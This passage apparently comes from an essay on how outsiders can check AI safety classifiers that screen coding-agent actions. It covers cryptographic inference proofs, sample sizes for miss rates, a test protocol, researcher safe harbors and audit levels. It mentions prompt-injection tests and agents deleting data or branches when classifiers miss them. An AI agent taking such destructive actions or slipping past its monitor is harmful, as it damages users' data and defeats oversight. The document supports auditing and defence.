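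Until recently, these proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and a model makes one pass for each token it generates.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved every step of a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, depending on the model and the length of the text. A 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents to prove. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could use Sable for a secret classifier.

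Anthropic has built a system, FlashProve, that does hide the weights. According to Solberg, one H100 can process about 111 tokens a second for a Llama model with 400 billion parameters, and each proof is about 19 megabytes. By default, a proof covers only the next token after a passage of 1,024 tokens. A single token could contain the whole verdict from auto mode's fast stage, which answers yes or no. The input limit is probably a bigger obstacle, since the record of a long coding session would exceed 1,024 tokens.

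*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports proving a coding assistant's whole run in about 100 seconds and checking the proof in 0.28 seconds. A developer could also save money by proving only a random sample. If a session had 100 reviewed actions of 4,096 tokens each, proving them all at Solberg's price would cost $6.40, but proving just one would cost about six cents. As with signed logs, the developer would have to commit to every verdict before learning which ones it had to prove.

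*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation than an earlier system. It commits to a model run in about six milliseconds, whereas the earlier system took 388 seconds to prove one. However, the new method replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones, and its proofs include some of the model's weights.

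The whole-number version of a model also differs slightly from the model the developer normally runs. In Solberg's test, the two versions chose the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. A developer that used such proofs would need to serve the whole-number classifier to its customers and have a tester measure that version's miss rate. Song's proposal avoids this problem by spot-checking the ordinary calculation within a tolerance for rounding. At its default settings, though, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass.

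Song also notes that a proof for the main model doesn't cover an external classifier, which needs its own commitment. A company could truthfully advertise "provable inference" for its agent while proving nothing about the classifier that checks the agent's actions. Even if the company also provided a proof for the classifier, a user whose remote branches had disappeared would learn only that the right model had read the delete command and allowed it.

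### How many cases a test needs

A tester who wants to show that a classifier rarely misses dangerous actions needs a surprisingly large number of cases. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are an independent random sample, the probability of seeing no misses in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a classifier misses 5% of the cases it should catch, its chance of catching every case in a test first falls below 5% when the test has 59 cases. A perfect score on 59 cases therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is under 5%. To support a claim that it is under 1%, the tester needs 299 cases without a miss.

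Even a good classifier can easily fail a test this small. If its true miss rate is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss. With 181 cases, the tester can allow up to four misses and still support the same claim, and the classifier's chance of passing rises to 70%.

Measuring a miss rate is different from showing that it falls below a limit. To estimate a rate p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, the tester needs roughly

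n = 1.96² × p(1−p) / e²

Estimating a rate near 17% with a margin of three percentage points takes about 600 cases. Anthropic's 52 cases give a margin of about ten points. Comparing versions takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 17% to 14%, a tester would need about 2,300 cases per version, or fewer if both versions were tested on the same cases.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed |
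|---|---|
| Miss rate under 5%, with no misses | 59 |
| Miss rate under 5%, with one miss | 93 |
| Miss rate under 1%, with no misses | 299 |
| A rate near 17%, to within three points | About 600 |

These numbers assume independent cases, so running the same case again doesn't count as a new one. If a tester runs each scenario m times, and the results of those runs have a correlation of ρ, then N runs are worth only

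N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For the prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, N is 720 and m is 10. The upper limits of 0.4% and about 4% given earlier correspond to ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. If ρ is 0.5, the test is worth 131 cases and the limit is 2.3%. When no attack succeeds in any run, the results can't show what ρ is, so the safe choice is about 4%.

Repeating a scenario is still useful because some attacks work only occasionally. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. But testing more scenarios would have narrowed the limit more.

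Even the 4% applies only to attacks like those in the sample. The testers tuned those attacks to an older Anthropic model, and they couldn't draw them at random from the attacks users will face because nobody has a list of future attacks. A tester can at least define each set of attacks clearly, for example as "attempts to delete shared data after a vague request", and report a separate miss rate for each.

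A tester could collect dangerous actions by randomly sampling real traffic, but if one reviewed call in 1,000 is dangerous, finding 600 would mean labelling about 600,000 calls. A second detector could reduce this work by picking out suspicious calls. The tester would label all of those, plus a random 1% of the rest, and count each dangerous call found in the 1% as a hundred. Without the random 1%, the test would leave out every dangerous action that both detectors missed.

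### A test that outsiders could trust

A workable test of a classifier could run like this:

1. The tester writes at least 600 dangerous cases, each based on a different situation, and several thousand harmless ones to measure the false-positive rate.
2. People chosen by the tester, the developer and a group of users label the cases separately, before the classifier gives any verdicts.
3. The tester publishes a plan with the number of cases, the scoring method and the date for reporting results. It also publishes a hash of each case, which fixes the cases without revealing them.
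4. The developer names one version of the classifier, including its rules and the software that selects its inputs, and keeps that version unchanged during the test.
5. The tester runs everything once, unless the plan calls for repeats, and publishes the result on the promised date. The developer can reply in public but can't stop publication.
6. The score expires when the developer changes the model, the rules or the inputs. The tester then reruns the old cases to look for new faults and adds fresh ones, because the developer may have seen the old ones.

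Labellers will disagree about what a user consented to, and the tester should show how much this changes the results. Suppose all three labellers call 500 cases dangerous, and two of the three call another 120 dangerous. If the classifier misses 60 of the first group and 45 of the second, its miss rate is 12% on the unanimous cases but 17% on all 620. Readers would learn more if the tester published both figures than if it forced the labellers to agree.

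The developer could learn the secret cases by reading its own server logs during the test. The tester could require the developer not to keep the data, as OpenAI says it has done for some outside assessments, but this relies on the developer keeping its promise. Alternatively, the tester could run the test in an isolated environment like the one Schnabl and colleagues built.

An assessor's contract has to guarantee the freedom to publish. OpenAI's agreements with assessors require OpenAI's approval before publication and treat the assessor's work and the contract terms as confidential. One published excerpt makes an exception for noncommercial research on technology that OpenAI has made generally available. A similar exception for classifiers already in use would be a good start, since the developer has less reason for secrecy once customers depend on the product.

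The plan also makes it harder to hide bad results. If a public register lists ten planned tests and the developer publishes results from only seven, readers can ask about the other three. The register won't include tests that the developer ran but never entered, so an auditor would have to look for them in the company's records.

Developers question how exactly an outsider can repeat their tests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, from the prompts to the scoring rules, both of which are often hard to get. It adds that models can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Developers therefore have good reason to preserve each version they test. These problems matter less for a tester who uses new cases on the current product.

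### Protection for researchers nobody hired

Some of the most useful evidence about auto mode comes from people who have no contract with the developer, such as the university researchers who measured the 81% miss rate. They can publish without the developer's permission, but they also lack its protection. Testing a classifier requires making an agent attempt things like data theft, which the developer may see as an attack. It might then close the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

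*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "safe harbors", legal protection for safety research and auditing done in good faith. Governments and developers would both have to provide them, because a law can limit lawsuits, but the developer decides whether to restore a suspended account. Researchers and auditors would be protected only if they followed good practice. For a classifier, that could mean using only their own files and accounts, stopping once an attack has worked, and telling the developer before publishing instructions that others could copy.

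Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone is harmed and nobody has to pay for it. A researcher who deletes a stranger's database to prove a point should still be liable, but a developer shouldn't be able to use its terms of service to punish someone for publishing an accurate miss rate.

Such protection places little burden on developers and brings in testers they didn't choose. It can't replace a commissioned test, because unaffiliated researchers usually can't freeze a version, see the classifier's inputs or check whether the developer left out results.

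### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels apply to audits of AI companies and their systems, so a classifier would be only one part of what such an audit covers.

| Level | Time and access | What it could show about a classifier | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the auditor can switch safety classifiers on and off | How much the classifier adds in the auditor's own tests | $300,000–$600,000 |
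| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, test logs and staff interviews | Whether the tested version is in use, and whether the company picked favourable results | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and undisclosed changes | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company | Several million dollars a year |

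At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value. Level 2 is the lowest level that would help much in checking whether a developer reported all its results, because the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and can look for missing ones. A company determined to hide a bad result could probably still succeed. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

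Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. If large investments began soon, they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. Their descriptions of what each level can't detect are still useful, because they make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as a full investigation.

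Level 4 would be out of proportion for a classifier that stops ordinary coding mistakes, but less so for a weapons classifier.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Under the protocol, the public has to trust the tester's secret cases instead of the developer's. A careless tester could write absurdly hard attacks or label harmless actions as dangerous. To guard against this, the tester could publish a random tenth of the cases after the test and never use them again. Readers could check these against the hashes published beforehand, so the tester couldn't substitute better ones. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The tester could therefore show the developer the cases the classifier missed shortly before publication and print any objections next to the results.

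Published cases can also help attackers. The tester can release the miss rate at once and hold back the details of a working attack until the developer has had time to fix the flaw. Keeping the miss rate secret would be harder to justify, since customers need it to decide which tasks to give the agent.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because coding sessions contain passwords, unpublished code and sometimes other people's data. Most of the protocol can use invented projects. For the part that needs real traffic, the tester could use sessions from people who had agreed to share them, as Anthropic did in its own analysis, though those people may not be typical. Signed logs can store hashes instead of text. Because many commands are short enough to guess, each would need to be combined with a random value, known only to the user and the server, before it is hashed.

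Most of the cost of a test is paying people to write and label the cases. If three labellers each spend ten minutes per case on 600 dangerous cases and earn $100 an hour, their work costs $30,000. Writing the cases, labelling the harmless ones and running the agent would add to that. A small company might struggle to pay for this after every update, but it could rerun the old cases each time and commission a full test once or twice a year. It would then need to tell customers that the last full score came from an earlier version.

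Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs would add overhead to every action they covered. That would be justified if there were reason to suspect that a developer was secretly skipping its classifier or swapping it for a cheaper one. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI does this, but there is plenty of evidence that their classifiers miss dangerous actions. If the budget is limited, a published hash for each version and a registered outside test should therefore come first.
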